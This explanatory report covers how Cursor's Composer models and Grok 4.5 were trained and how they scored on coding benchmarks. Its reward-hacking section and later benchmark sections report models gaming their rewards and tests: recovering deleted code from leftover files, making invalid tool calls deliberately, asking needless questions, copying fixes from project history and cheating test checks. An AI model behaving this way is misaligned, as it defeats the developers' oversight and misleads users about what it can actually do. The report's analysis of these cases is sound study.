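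Cursor did not publish its values for $k$ and $q$, so this example uses $k=1$ and $q=0.5$. The formula becomes $C(x)=2(\sqrt{1+x}-1)$, where $x$ is just the number of tool calls. On an easy task such as the `median` repair, one attempt might need 3 calls and another 8. On a hard task, such as moving a large program to a new database, the attempts might need 99 and 104.

| Task | Shorter attempt | Penalty | Longer attempt | Penalty | Cost of the 5 extra calls |
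|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 calls | 2.0 | 8 calls | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Hard | 99 calls | 18.0 | 104 calls | 18.5 | 0.5 |

Five wasted calls add four times as much to the penalty on the easy task as on the hard one. The hard task has a much larger total penalty, but Cursor compares each attempt only with others at the same task. If every attempt at the database job takes around 100 calls, they all lose about 18 points, and the comparison between them barely changes.

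This method can still train the model to give up. Suppose an attempt at the database job gives up after 20 calls. Its penalty is 7.2, nearly 11 points less than the penalty for a success after 99 calls. To prevent training from favouring the failed attempt, a correct solution must be worth more than that difference. The weighting of correctness against length therefore matters as much as the formula, and Cursor did not publish it either. Cursor did report that the penalty taught the model a good habit, making several tool calls at once, which lowers $x$ by saving turns.

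Cassano also refused to discuss the reward signal in the interview. Much of what Cursor published builds on papers by other research groups, so SpaceXAI could have found those ideas on its own. The partnership gave SpaceXAI a way to learn Cursor's unpublished settings, along with engineers who knew which variants had failed.

### What Composer 2 gained

Cursor published the following scores, which are percentages of tasks solved, in March 2026. SWE-bench Multilingual contains real bugs from projects in several programming languages, and CursorBench is Cursor's own test.

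| Test | Kimi K2.5, as its maker reported | Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's harness | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | none | 36.0 | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8 | 47.3 | 47.9 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 beat Composer 1.5 by 17.1 points on CursorBench, 7.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 13.8 on Terminal-Bench. It also outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2%) on CursorBench, but not OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9%).

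The gain over Kimi K2.5 depends heavily on the test. On CursorBench it was 25.3 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual it was 8.6 points when Kimi ran in Cursor's harness, but 0.7 using Moonshot's own figure for Kimi. On Terminal-Bench the same two comparisons give 14.4 and 10.9 points, respectively. Kimi evidently did worse in a harness it had not trained in, so part of the large gain on CursorBench may come from familiarity with Cursor's tools. That familiarity would still benefit Cursor's customers, who use those tools every day. It would help less with a model like Grok 4.5, which also had to work in SpaceXAI's own software.

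The table can't show how much came from continued pretraining and how much from RL, because Composer 2 had both.

### How Cursor builds CursorBench

Cursor wrote its own benchmark because public ones had stopped matching what its customers experienced. Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that many public tests consist of small bug fixes with long, precise instructions, and that their answers often end up in training data.

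CursorBench takes its tasks from real sessions, mostly by Cursor's own engineers. A feature called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that produced it, so each task comes with that request and a solution that a programmer accepted. Many tasks involve private code that other companies' models are unlikely to have been trained on. The median task changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, but the median request is 390 characters long. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a profile of the engineer who maintains the test, describes one request that consists of an error report and the word "fix".

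In another task, a programmer complains that a job reports failure although its second and third attempts succeeded. The model gets the code and a set of logs with unrelated warnings. A model that reads only the file in the complaint will not find the cause, because the code itself looks fine. The fault is in a separate tool that converts the code before it runs, and it made an error from the first attempt reappear at the end.

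Requests this vague have many acceptable answers, so AI agents grade the results. Cursor also runs experiments on live traffic to see whether users seem satisfied, because programmers can be annoyed by a solution that a grader scored well. Jain reports that CursorBench rankings match those signs of satisfaction more closely than public benchmarks do.

CursorBench is thoughtfully designed, but Cursor writes the tasks, runs the tests and sells one of the models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes its CursorBench figures from Cursor's leaderboard, so they are not an independent measurement. Keeping the code private also depends on how Cursor handles it, and an old copy later ended up in Grok 4.5's training data by accident.

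Scores from different versions of the test are not comparable. Composer 2 solved 61.3% of the tasks in the March version. On version 4.0, which Cursor filled with longer problems, the newer Composer 2.5 solved only 27.7%.

### What changed in Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi K2.5 model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Composer 2.5's training as the earlier process with two main changes.

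One method was *targeted textual feedback*. A rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens but earn only one reward, at the end. Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the message "Tool not found", then makes hundreds of valid calls and finishes the job. The reward will be high despite the mistake. If anything, training will make the mistake slightly more likely, because it reinforces everything in a successful attempt.

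Cursor dealt with this by going back to the point just before the mistake, inserting a hint, such as a reminder listing the available tools, and running the same model again. The hint might lower the probability of calling the missing tool from 60% to 2% and raise that of calling a suitable one from 20% to 80%. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those it had with the hint, for that turn only, while the usual reward still applies to the whole rollout. The model learns to act as if it had been reminded, and no stronger model is needed as a teacher. Cursor also used this method for coding style and communication, but it has not published a test of how much the method added.

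The other change was that Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as it had for Composer 2, though it didn't give either total. One way to make these tasks is *feature deletion*. An agent receives a working project with a large set of tests and removes one feature while keeping the rest intact. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the original tests show whether it succeeded.

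This method appeals because real programmers have already written both the feature and the tests. Each project still has to be made to run, and Cursor used AI for that as well. *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* describes how an earlier Composer model prepared projects for training the next one. In one case, it installed several missing programs, failed to start the application, and then created a fake user account so that the application would run. Groups of agents later used a more elaborate version of this approach to build environments for Grok 4.5.

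### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. Cursor found two cases in the training of Composer 2.5, both in artificial tasks. In one, the model was supposed to rebuild a deleted function. It found a leftover file where a Python tool had stored information about the code, worked out the file's format and recovered the function's *signature*, the line that defines its name and inputs. In the other, it converted compiled Java files back into readable code to reconstruct another company's programming interface.

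This is a problem in training, even though a programmer might be praised for it at work, because the model is rewarded for finding an existing answer and gets less practice at working one out. Cursor caught both cases with AI agents that monitored the rollouts. Scaling up its artificial tasks also created more opportunities for such shortcuts, since it is difficult to delete every trace of a feature from a large project.

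Earlier versions of Composer had exploited flaws in the reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that learns from how customers respond, such as whether they keep the model's edits, and can produce a new version about every five hours. At first the system threw out any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided the penalty that a real attempt would probably have brought. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as failures.

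Composer also learned to ask unnecessary questions. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so asking a question was safer than making a risky edit. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real customers, who notice when the work isn't done. That seems right for broken tool calls, but needless questions are harder to notice, and Cursor discovered these through its own monitoring.

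The same habit can inflate benchmark scores. After Composer 2.5 came out, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* examined tests made from old public bugs, whose fixes are already online. In one run, Composer 2.5 searched the project's history for the change that fixed the bug and applied it. When Cursor removed that history and blocked most internet access, the model's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, the largest drop of any model in the study, and from 79.2% to 71.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Jain did not retest Composer 2, so some of its 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual in March may also have come from fixes it looked up.

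## How was the joint model trained, and which company did what?

Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 from a model that Moonshot had pretrained. Grok 4.5 started from V9, a new foundation model with 1.5 trillion parameters, and xAI probably did most of V9's pretraining. Cursor then supplied trillions of tokens for further training and built at least some of the tasks the model was trained on. Neither company has published a full account of who did what, so this division of work is partly inferred from dates and the wording of their announcements.

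### The missed date in June

Musk said on 25 May that V9 had finished pretraining and that xAI would release it in two to three weeks, but xAI had not released it by mid-June. According to NDTV Profit (2026), V9 was about three times the size of v8-small, the model that answered Grok users on X at the time.

Cursor's Truell made the next forecast at Compile, the company's first conference. He said that training was under way and that the model should ship within a few weeks, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. Cursor posted the speech online on 22 June and the model came out 16 days later, so his looser forecast was correct.

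The later stages of training were still running when Truell described it as "under way", although Musk said pretraining had ended four weeks earlier. On 28 June, Musk wrote that Grok 4.5 was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla and that RL was still improving it significantly. xAI was therefore still training the model about two weeks after customers should have had it.

The Information reported on 7 July that the release was then delayed briefly for efficiency. Grok 4.5 went on sale the next day, 44 days after Musk's announcement and 23 to 30 days later than he had forecast. Musk may have underestimated how long the later stages would take. But his forecast was for V9, before the name Grok 4.5 was public, so xAI may originally have planned to release a version with less RL.

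### A new base, then Cursor's data

Cursor's forum post *Grok 4.5 is now available!* describes the order of training most clearly. The companies began with "a new pretrained mixture-of-experts model" and continued training it on the Cursor data.

SpaceXAI has described only in general terms how it prepared its data. It removed duplicates, scored documents for quality and selected material by subject. Removing duplicates matters a lot for code, because programmers copy from one another. If 10,000 public projects contain the same faulty `median` function, a model trained on all of them is trained to reproduce the fault 10,000 times.

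The launch posts do not give V9's size, so the figure of 1.5 trillion parameters comes from Musk's statements. The companies also did not publish the share of those parameters that the model uses for each token, which determines most of the cost of training and running it. handyai's *Model Drop* notes that the model's knowledge cutoff is also unpublished.

Musk called the training on Cursor's data "supplemental", which may understate its scale. Cursor has said only that the data came to "trillions" of tokens, but even two or three trillion would equal between an eighth and a fifth of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5.

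The timing of the Cursor data is less certain. NDTV Profit reports that Musk said in May, when V9 had just finished, that the run had included a large amount of Cursor data. The June post and Cursor's forum post both say the data was added after pretraining. These accounts are consistent if Musk's "finished" covered both pretraining and the training that followed. xAI could also have used some Cursor data during pretraining and the rest later.

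Cursor trained Composer mainly on code but chose a broader mix for Grok 4.5, adding scientific and technical problems, research papers and other office work. A week before the release, Lee Robinson, who works on model behaviour at Cursor, said in the conference talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026) that Cursor wanted its next model to be good at more than coding.

Robinson also told the audience that Cursor kept its own code out of training so that its private benchmark would remain a fair test. According to the launch post a week later, the filtering missed an old copy of that code, which ended up in the training data by accident. This is a reason for some caution about how closely either company controlled the rest of the data.

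### Attempts that last for hours

In the RL stage, the model trained on hundreds of thousands of tasks. Most were multi-step software engineering tasks, and the others covered other technical work. Some tasks had automatic checks, such as tests that a program must pass. Other models graded the rest, presumably including work like financial reports that a simple test can't check.

SpaceXAI wrote that a single rollout could run for many hours while training continued on tens of thousands of chips. Long rollouts make RL compute-intensive. For example, if the model makes 16 attempts at a task and each takes six hours, the system uses 96 hours of running time for one comparison between attempts. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that comparison.

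They also worsen the problem of outdated rollouts that Cursor had faced with Composer. If the training software updates the parameters every ten minutes, the first steps of a six-hour rollout come from a model that is 36 updates old by the end. SpaceXAI called its system "highly asynchronous" but did not explain how it dealt with this, so it is unclear whether it adopted Cursor's solution of loading new parameters mid-rollout.

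SpaceXAI wrote that it had focused on "per-token intelligence", or roughly, solving more while writing less. A length penalty like Composer's would encourage that, but neither company has confirmed using one for the joint model.

### Practice tasks built by agents

Cursor's staff could not have written hundreds of thousands of tasks by hand, especially since many had to be too hard for the best existing models. Cursor therefore built a system in which an engineer describes a problem and how to verify a solution, and a large group of AI agents builds, tests and improves the *environment*. An environment is everything the model needs to attempt the task, such as the program's files, its data and the tools for running it.

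Cursor gave no example, so this one is invented. An engineer wants a task about an online shop that sometimes charges customers twice when their connection drops. The engineer specifies the fault and a check, in which a hidden program replays 1,000 orders with random interruptions and no customer may be charged twice. The agents write the shop's software, fill its database, generate months of logs and plant the fault. They then run the check on a correct repair, which should pass, and on several plausible but incorrect ones, which should fail.

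That last step matters because a broken task can look like a hard one. If the hidden program contains a mistake, even the best models will fail the task, and a system that looks only for tasks they fail will keep it. Feature deletion, the method Cursor used for Composer 2.5, largely avoids this problem because the original feature proves that a solution exists. An environment that agents build from a description lacks this proof. Cursor says its agents tested each environment, but it has not reported how many they discarded.

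Cursor claims that some environments would have taken "teams of hundreds of engineers months to build". If that means 200 engineers for two months, a single environment would represent about 33 engineer-years of work. Agents can produce that much code, but engineers might have needed less of it to teach the same skill. Cursor did not publish an environment that would let outsiders judge.

Cursor's researchers also used agents for other parts of the work. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of Robinson's talk with a full transcript, describes how they start training runs from Slack. Agents watch the runs and alert a researcher if something fails, since an unnoticed fault could waste six hours. Some researchers leave groups of agents to produce difficult problems without supervision.

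Earlier models also helped with grading. One of Robinson's slides shows Composer 2.5 with three smaller models derived from it, including ones labelled "Reward" and "Judge". The launch post for Grok 4.5 describes the agent-built environments as a way of using "the previous model" to speed up the next, and it calls Composer 2.5 "our previous model". Composer 2.5, a descendant of Kimi, therefore probably helped make Grok 4.5's practice tasks and may have graded some of its attempts, although Grok 4.5 did not start from Kimi's parameters.

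Robinson said that while training the new model, Cursor noticed models reward hacking by looking up solutions in a project's history and online, as Composer 2.5 had done. Robinson did not say whether the training tasks had the protections that Cursor added to its benchmark runs.

### Who trained the model?

The two chief executives described the work differently. Musk called V9 "our" foundation model and mentioned Cursor only as a source of data. Truell said Cursor had trained a model from scratch, and The Decoder introduced it in June as Cursor's "first fully self-trained AI model". After the launch, The Information's Peers column credited mainly SpaceX in its headline, *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*.

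Musk and Truell were probably talking about the same model. Truell promised a large model, trained from scratch and useful beyond coding, within a few weeks. Grok 4.5 fits that description, and Cursor called it "our first model trained with SpaceXAI". Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition* gives Truell's model the same number of parameters as V9, although that number may have come from Musk.

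The statements are consistent if "from scratch" means that the model wasn't built on an existing one. Composer 2.5 began as a downloaded Chinese model, while the partners trained V9 from random starting values, whichever company's engineers ran the pretraining. On that reading, Truell's wording overstates Cursor's share of the credit for a joint project, and Musk's understates it.

Judging by the dates, xAI probably led the pretraining. SpaceX and Cursor signed their compute agreement on 19 April, and V9 finished pretraining at most 36 days later. That would have been little time to design the model, prepare the data and complete the run, so xAI had probably designed V9 before the agreement and may already have begun training it. Cursor's staff could still have joined before pretraining ended, since Cursor wrote in May that it was training the larger model "together with SpaceXAI".

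The RL work is much harder to divide up. Cursor wrote that "we" developed the system of agents that built the environments, and SpaceXAI wrote of "our" RL training and "our stack". Both are probably right, since SpaceXAI had the chips and software for very large runs, and Cursor had existing tasks and graders, and engineers who had already done this work for Composer. The compute agreement committed Cursor to contribute staff and know-how as well as data, so Musk's description of Cursor's role was incomplete.

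### The figures for chips and computing power

The companies and the press have given several figures for the scale of the training, and they measure different things.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, May | a million "H100-equivalents" | the capacity of Colossus 2, the newer part of Colossus |
| Cursor, May | 10 times more total compute | the plan for the new model, apparently compared with Composer 2.5 |
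| Truell, June | 10 to 20 times more compute | the new model, compared with Cursor's earlier ones |
| Machine Heart, June | more than 100,000 chips | pretraining |
| SpaceXAI, July | tens of thousands of GB300 chips | the training of Grok 4.5 |

The million is measured in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power the industry bases on an older Nvidia chip, the H100. A GB300 does roughly as much of the arithmetic used in training as two and a half H100s, so a million H100-equivalents would be about 400,000 GB300s. Even 90,000 GB300s would be less than a quarter of that, so the joint model apparently used only part of the site.

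Machine Heart's figure of over 100,000 chips contradicts SpaceXAI's "tens of thousands" if both refer to the same kind of chip. The figures are consistent if Machine Heart's source was counting H100-equivalents, because 100,000 of those would be about 40,000 GB300s. Otherwise, SpaceXAI's figure is safer because SpaceXAI ran the machines, while Machine Heart's article is a second-hand account of a speech. The article also reports that some observers asked for evidence of the model sizes it gives for Opus and GPT-5.5.

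The two multiples are easier to reconcile. Cursor announced a multiple of ten in May, and Truell gave a range in June, perhaps because the plan had grown or because some earlier Cursor models had used less computing power than Composer 2.5. Lake (2026), in *Cursor’s 25-year-old CEO turned a Discord server into a talent pipeline*, says the comparison was with the most computing power Cursor had ever used, which favours the explanation that the plan had grown.

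### An estimate of the training compute

Neither company has published the total number of calculations, but the multiple of ten allows a rough estimate starting from Kimi K2.5, whose size and training data are public.

For each token in training, a model performs about six operations per parameter it uses. Predicting the next token takes two of them, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Kimi uses 32 billion parameters per token. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. That gives

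$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (30.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{24}$$

operations for Kimi's pretraining.

Cursor said that its own additional training and RL used 85% of Composer 2.5's compute, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the other 15% was Kimi's pretraining, which used $5.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, Composer 2.5 used $5.9 \times 10^{24} / 0.15$, or about $3.9 \times 10^{25}$, in total. The joint model, at ten times that, would have used about $4 \times 10^{26}$.

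This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Cursor's 15% covers both rounds of Kimi's pretraining. If it covers only the 15 trillion tokens that Moonshot added for K2.5, the result falls to about $1.9 \times 10^{26}$.
- The factor of ten applies to Composer 2.5's whole total, including Kimi's share. If Cursor multiplied only its own 85%, the result is $3.3 \times 10^{26}$.
- The companies carried out the plan they announced in May. The upper end of Truell's range, a factor of 20, would give nearly $8 \times 10^{26}$.
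- Moonshot's own RL on Kimi was small enough to ignore. If it wasn't, the estimate is too low.
- Cursor counts compute in operations, and not in hours of chip time.

The hardware could have performed $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations in the 80 days between the compute agreement and the release. That would take about 58,000 GB300s, consistent with "tens of thousands", if each completed $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, a bit under half of its theoretical maximum.

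The assumption that Cursor counts operations is the one most likely to be wrong, because pretraining could account for only a small part of such a large total. If V9 used the same share of its parameters per token as Kimi, about 3%, and the same number of tokens, its pretraining took about $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or 2% of the estimate. V9 may have used a larger share or more tokens, but even using all 1.5 trillion parameters for every token would have taken only $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ operations for the same number of tokens.

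RL would have to fill most of the gap, but an hour of RL tends to involve far fewer operations than an hour of pretraining. Much of the time goes into generating rollouts, which takes two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in pretraining. Generation also usually leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, because the model writes one token at a time. If Cursor's percentages and multiples refer to chip time, Grok 4.5's training could have used several times fewer operations than $4 \times 10^{26}$.

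In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and many of them far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. The estimate for Grok 4.5 is four times that threshold. If it is right, SpaceXAI and Cursor used far more computing power than Anthropic needed for a typical model. But the estimate could well be off by a factor of four, and Kaplan said only "most", so Opus 4.8 may or may not have been below the threshold.

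Even if xAI pretrained V9 almost alone, much of Grok 4.5's coding ability could still come from the later stages, in which Cursor had more to offer. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same prediction error after pretraining, about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability that Anthropic uses. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale RL can make a model much more capable without changing how well its base predicts text.

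## Did the model match Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5?

Grok 4.5 came close to both models at coding, though the ranking varies by test. In SpaceXAI's launch scores, it beat Opus 4.8 in three of five comparisons and GPT-5.5 in one of four. On a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it finished two points behind Opus 4.8 and one behind GPT-5.5. Some of these gaps are too small to be meaningful, and on one test, DeepSWE, Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 in one result and lost to it in another.

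### What the four coding tests ask

DeepSWE consists of 113 programming tasks in 91 active open-source projects. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's maker, Datacurve, wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects. A model is therefore unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The checks test what the finished program does, so a solution can pass even if it is built quite differently from Datacurve's own.

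SWE-Bench Pro uses problems from existing projects instead. The paper that introduced it, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), describes 1,865 problems from 41 projects and says some of the problems could take a professional programmer days. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's post *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 measures how well AI agents use a computer's command line. Its 89 tasks include compiling software, training a small model and repairing a badly configured system, and automatic tests check the state of the machine when the agent finishes. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) calls Terminal-Bench the standard test of its kind, but testers can choose the harness. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran a model from Alibaba's Qwen family inside Anthropic's Claude Code and allowed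 five hours per attempt.

SWE Marathon has 20 very large tasks. One is to build a C compiler that behaves like an existing compiler in 896 tests. Another is to build a workplace chat service similar to Slack, which an AI agent then clicks through to judge whether it is usable. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task, while the agents get between two and ten. An attempt counts only if it passes every required check, and none of the 13 combinations of model and harness in the paper succeeded more than 30% of the time.

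### The launch scores

SpaceXAI published the following percentages of tasks solved. The last two columns give Grok 4.5's lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where it lost.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 | Lead over Opus 4.8 | Lead over GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.0 | 62.0 | 55.75 | 64.31 | 66.1 | 6.25 | −2.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 53 | 59 | 67 | 70 | −6 | −14 |
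| SWE Marathon | 29.0 | 26.0 | none | 24.0 | 3.0 | none |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3 | 78.9 | 83.4 | 84.3 | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 80.4 | −4.5 | 6.1 |

Fable 5 leads every row except SWE Marathon, where Grok 4.5 leads. SpaceXAI wrote above its charts that Grok 4.5 "exceeds comparable leading models" at real engineering tasks. The table supports that claim only if "comparable" excludes Fable 5 and, in most rows, GPT-5.5.

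The SWE Marathon win is weak evidence. Desai and colleagues give each model five attempts at each of the 20 tasks. If SpaceXAI did the same, Grok 4.5 succeeded on three more attempts than Opus 4.8. For a score near 29% on 100 attempts, the standard error, a measure of how much a score would vary by chance, is about 4.5 points, so a three-point gap could easily disappear in a second run. Another reason for doubt is that Fable 5 scored two points lower than Opus 4.8 here, although it beat Opus 4.8 on all the other tests, mostly by a wide margin. GPT-5.5 is missing from this chart, although Desai and colleagues had tested it.

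On Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 are effectively tied, since their scores differ by 0.1 points and a single task is worth 1.1. Grok 4.5 leads Opus 4.8 by about four tasks. SpaceXAI's chart shows the same score, 78.9%, for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. But Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 itself and also found Grok 4.5 level with or ahead of both rivals.

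SWE-Bench Pro is harder to interpret because SpaceXAI took its rivals' scores from their makers or from public leaderboards, and it did not name the harness it used for Grok 4.5 on this test. The settings matter a lot here. Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0% when Cursor blocked most ways of looking up the original fixes. Grok 4.5 scored 64.7%, about halfway between those two numbers. Without knowing what it could look up, an outsider can't tell whether that score is better or worse than Composer 2.5's, let alone Anthropic's. According to Latent Space (2026), a newsletter for AI engineers, OpenAI's own evaluation team now considers the test saturated or fatally flawed.

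The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026) said that Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro "in some configurations", but the scores in the same article show Grok 4.5 losing. Grok 4.5 did narrowly beat Opus 4.7, which scored 64.3%.

### Why DeepSWE gave two answers

Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 on version 1.0 of DeepSWE and lost to it on version 1.1. Each gap equals about seven of the 113 tasks.

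Both versions use the same tasks, so the tasks don't explain the reversal. Datacurve mainly changed the grading, according to its post *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026). Version 1.0 ran the checks in the same environment where the agent had worked, so an agent could in principle tamper with the testing software and pass. Under version 1.1, the agent has to commit its changes (record them in the project's version history). The grader then copies only those changes into a clean environment and tests them there. Datacurve also removed some unreliable tests.

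The harness changed too. For version 1.0, Artificial Analysis ran each model in its maker's own product, so Grok 4.5 ran in Grok Build and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. For version 1.1, Datacurve ran all of them in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that works with any model. The grading, harness and tester therefore all changed between the two results.

Datacurve had also run Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent on version 1.0, and those runs fill part of the gap.

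| Model | Version 1.0, maker's own harness | Version 1.0, mini-SWE-agent | Version 1.1, mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0 | unknown | 53 |
| Opus 4.8 | 55.75 | 58 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.31 | 70 | 67 |

The new version made little difference to either rival when the harness stayed the same. Opus 4.8 gained one point and GPT-5.5 lost three. If the new version made as little difference to Grok 4.5, most of that model's nine-point fall came from the harness or the change of tester. Datacurve compared ten combinations of model and reasoning effort across the two versions, and the largest loss was 3.8 points. If Grok 4.5 lost that much because of the new version, more than five of its nine points would still be due to the other two changes.

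But Grok 4.5 was not among those ten, and the new grading may have affected its score differently. For example, if it often finished a job without committing its work, version 1.1 would fail solutions that version 1.0 had passed. Separating the two effects requires either the number missing from the table or a score for Grok 4.5 in Grok Build on version 1.1.

Opus 4.8 scored about two points higher in the plain harness than in its maker's own product, and GPT-5.5 scored about six points higher. Grok 4.5 seems to have done worse in the plain harness. That would make sense if its training had tied it closely to particular tools, much as Kimi K2.5 did worse when Cursor moved it into an unfamiliar harness. The weaker performance is also a disadvantage for anyone building the model into their own software.

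Desai and colleagues show how much a harness can change the same model's behavior. In their SWE Marathon runs, GPT-5.5 used a median of 4.8 million tokens per attempt in OpenAI's Codex but only 0.4 million in an open-source harness called Terminus 2. Attempts to cheat the checks accounted for 24% of its failures in Codex and 57% in Terminus 2. A score for "GPT-5.5" or "Grok 4.5" therefore reflects both the model and its harness.

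Which DeepSWE result is more relevant depends on how a buyer will use the model. Version 1.0 is more relevant to a programmer who works in Grok Build, because it tested that product, though its grading was easier to fool. Version 1.1's conditions are closer to those of a company that runs its own agents. Cursor's customers can't rely fully on either result, because neither run used Cursor.

### What Artificial Analysis found

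In independent results published on launch day, Grok 4.5 scored slightly below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reports a score of 54 on the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, up from 38 for SpaceXAI's previous model, Grok 4.3. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given 60 to Fable 5, 56 to Opus 4.8 and 55 to GPT-5.5 on the same version of the index. Google's models and all models with downloadable parameters scored below Grok 4.5.

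The firm's Coding Agent Index is closer to what the memo was about. Grok 4.5 scored 76 in Grok Build, one point behind Fable 5 in Claude Code and level with GPT-5.5 in Codex, at about half of GPT-5.5's cost per task. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, which implies it also finished ahead of Opus 4.8.

However, this index and SpaceXAI's launch chart use the same DeepSWE run, so they are not fully separate evidence. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that in July the index was the plain average of DeepSWE 1.0, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA, in which the agent answers questions about how a program works. Grok 4.5 scored 62.0 on DeepSWE, so it must have averaged about 83 on the other two tests to reach 76. It tied with GPT-5.5 when each model ran in its maker's own harness, the conditions that suited Grok 4.5 best.

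In August, Artificial Analysis began giving a zero to any Terminal-Bench attempt that passed by cheating, for example by downloading the published solution. The July scores for Grok 4.5 and its rivals came before that check, and it is unclear which model's score it would have lowered most.

Outside coding, the heaviest part of the Intelligence Index is GDPval-AA, a test of office work. A panel of AI models compares the results that different models produce, and the firm turns those judgements into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The human baseline is 1,000. Grok 4.5 was rated 1,543 and Opus 4.8 1,600. Under the usual Elo formula, the chance that the higher-rated side wins a comparison is

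$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(1600-1543)/400}} \approx 0.58$$

so the judges should prefer Opus 4.8's work in about 58 comparisons out of 100. GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1,531 in June, which would make it almost an even match for Grok 4.5. Ratings move as new models join, though, and Opus 4.8's own had fallen by 38 points in three weeks.

Grok 4.5 had the best result of any model at the time on τ³-Banking, which tests whether a model acting as a bank's customer-service agent can use the bank's software correctly over a long conversation. It solved 33% of the cases, compared with 31% for GPT-5.5.

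### It knew more and guessed more

Artificial Analysis also runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, in which a model may decline to answer. Grok 4.5 answered 52% of the questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. But its *hallucination rate* rose from 25% to 54%.

The second figure, 54%, is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all its answers. Out of 100 questions, Grok 4.5 got 52 right. Of the other 48, it got about 26 (54%) wrong and declined most of the remaining 22. The test's main score, its index, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so declining a question does not change the score, while a wrong guess cancels out a right answer. Grok 4.5's index is 52 − 26 = 26.

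The same arithmetic for Grok 4.3 gives this comparison, per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 | 68% |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 | 67% |

When Grok 4.5 gives an answer, it is about as likely to be right as its predecessor was. It answers far more often, and of the roughly 27 extra answers, 17 were right and 10 wrong. Its index score improved from 18 to 26, but whether the model is more useful depends on how much harm wrong answers do. Someone who can't check the answers might prefer the older model, which answers less often.

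Artificial Analysis notes that larger models commonly have more knowledge and answer more confidently, but Grok's history doesn't follow a simple trend. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported that Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and answered 39% of questions correctly, which gives an index of about zero. SpaceXAI had evidently made Grok 4.3 much more likely to decline questions it couldn't answer correctly, but Grok 4.5 lost a good part of that improvement.

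The knowledge test contributed almost nothing to the model's 16-point rise on the Intelligence Index. The accuracy score, which counts for 8% of the index, added about 1.4 points, but the score for avoiding hallucination, which counts for 4%, took away about 1.2. The rest of the rise came from other tests, such as the agentic ones, which make up half of the index.

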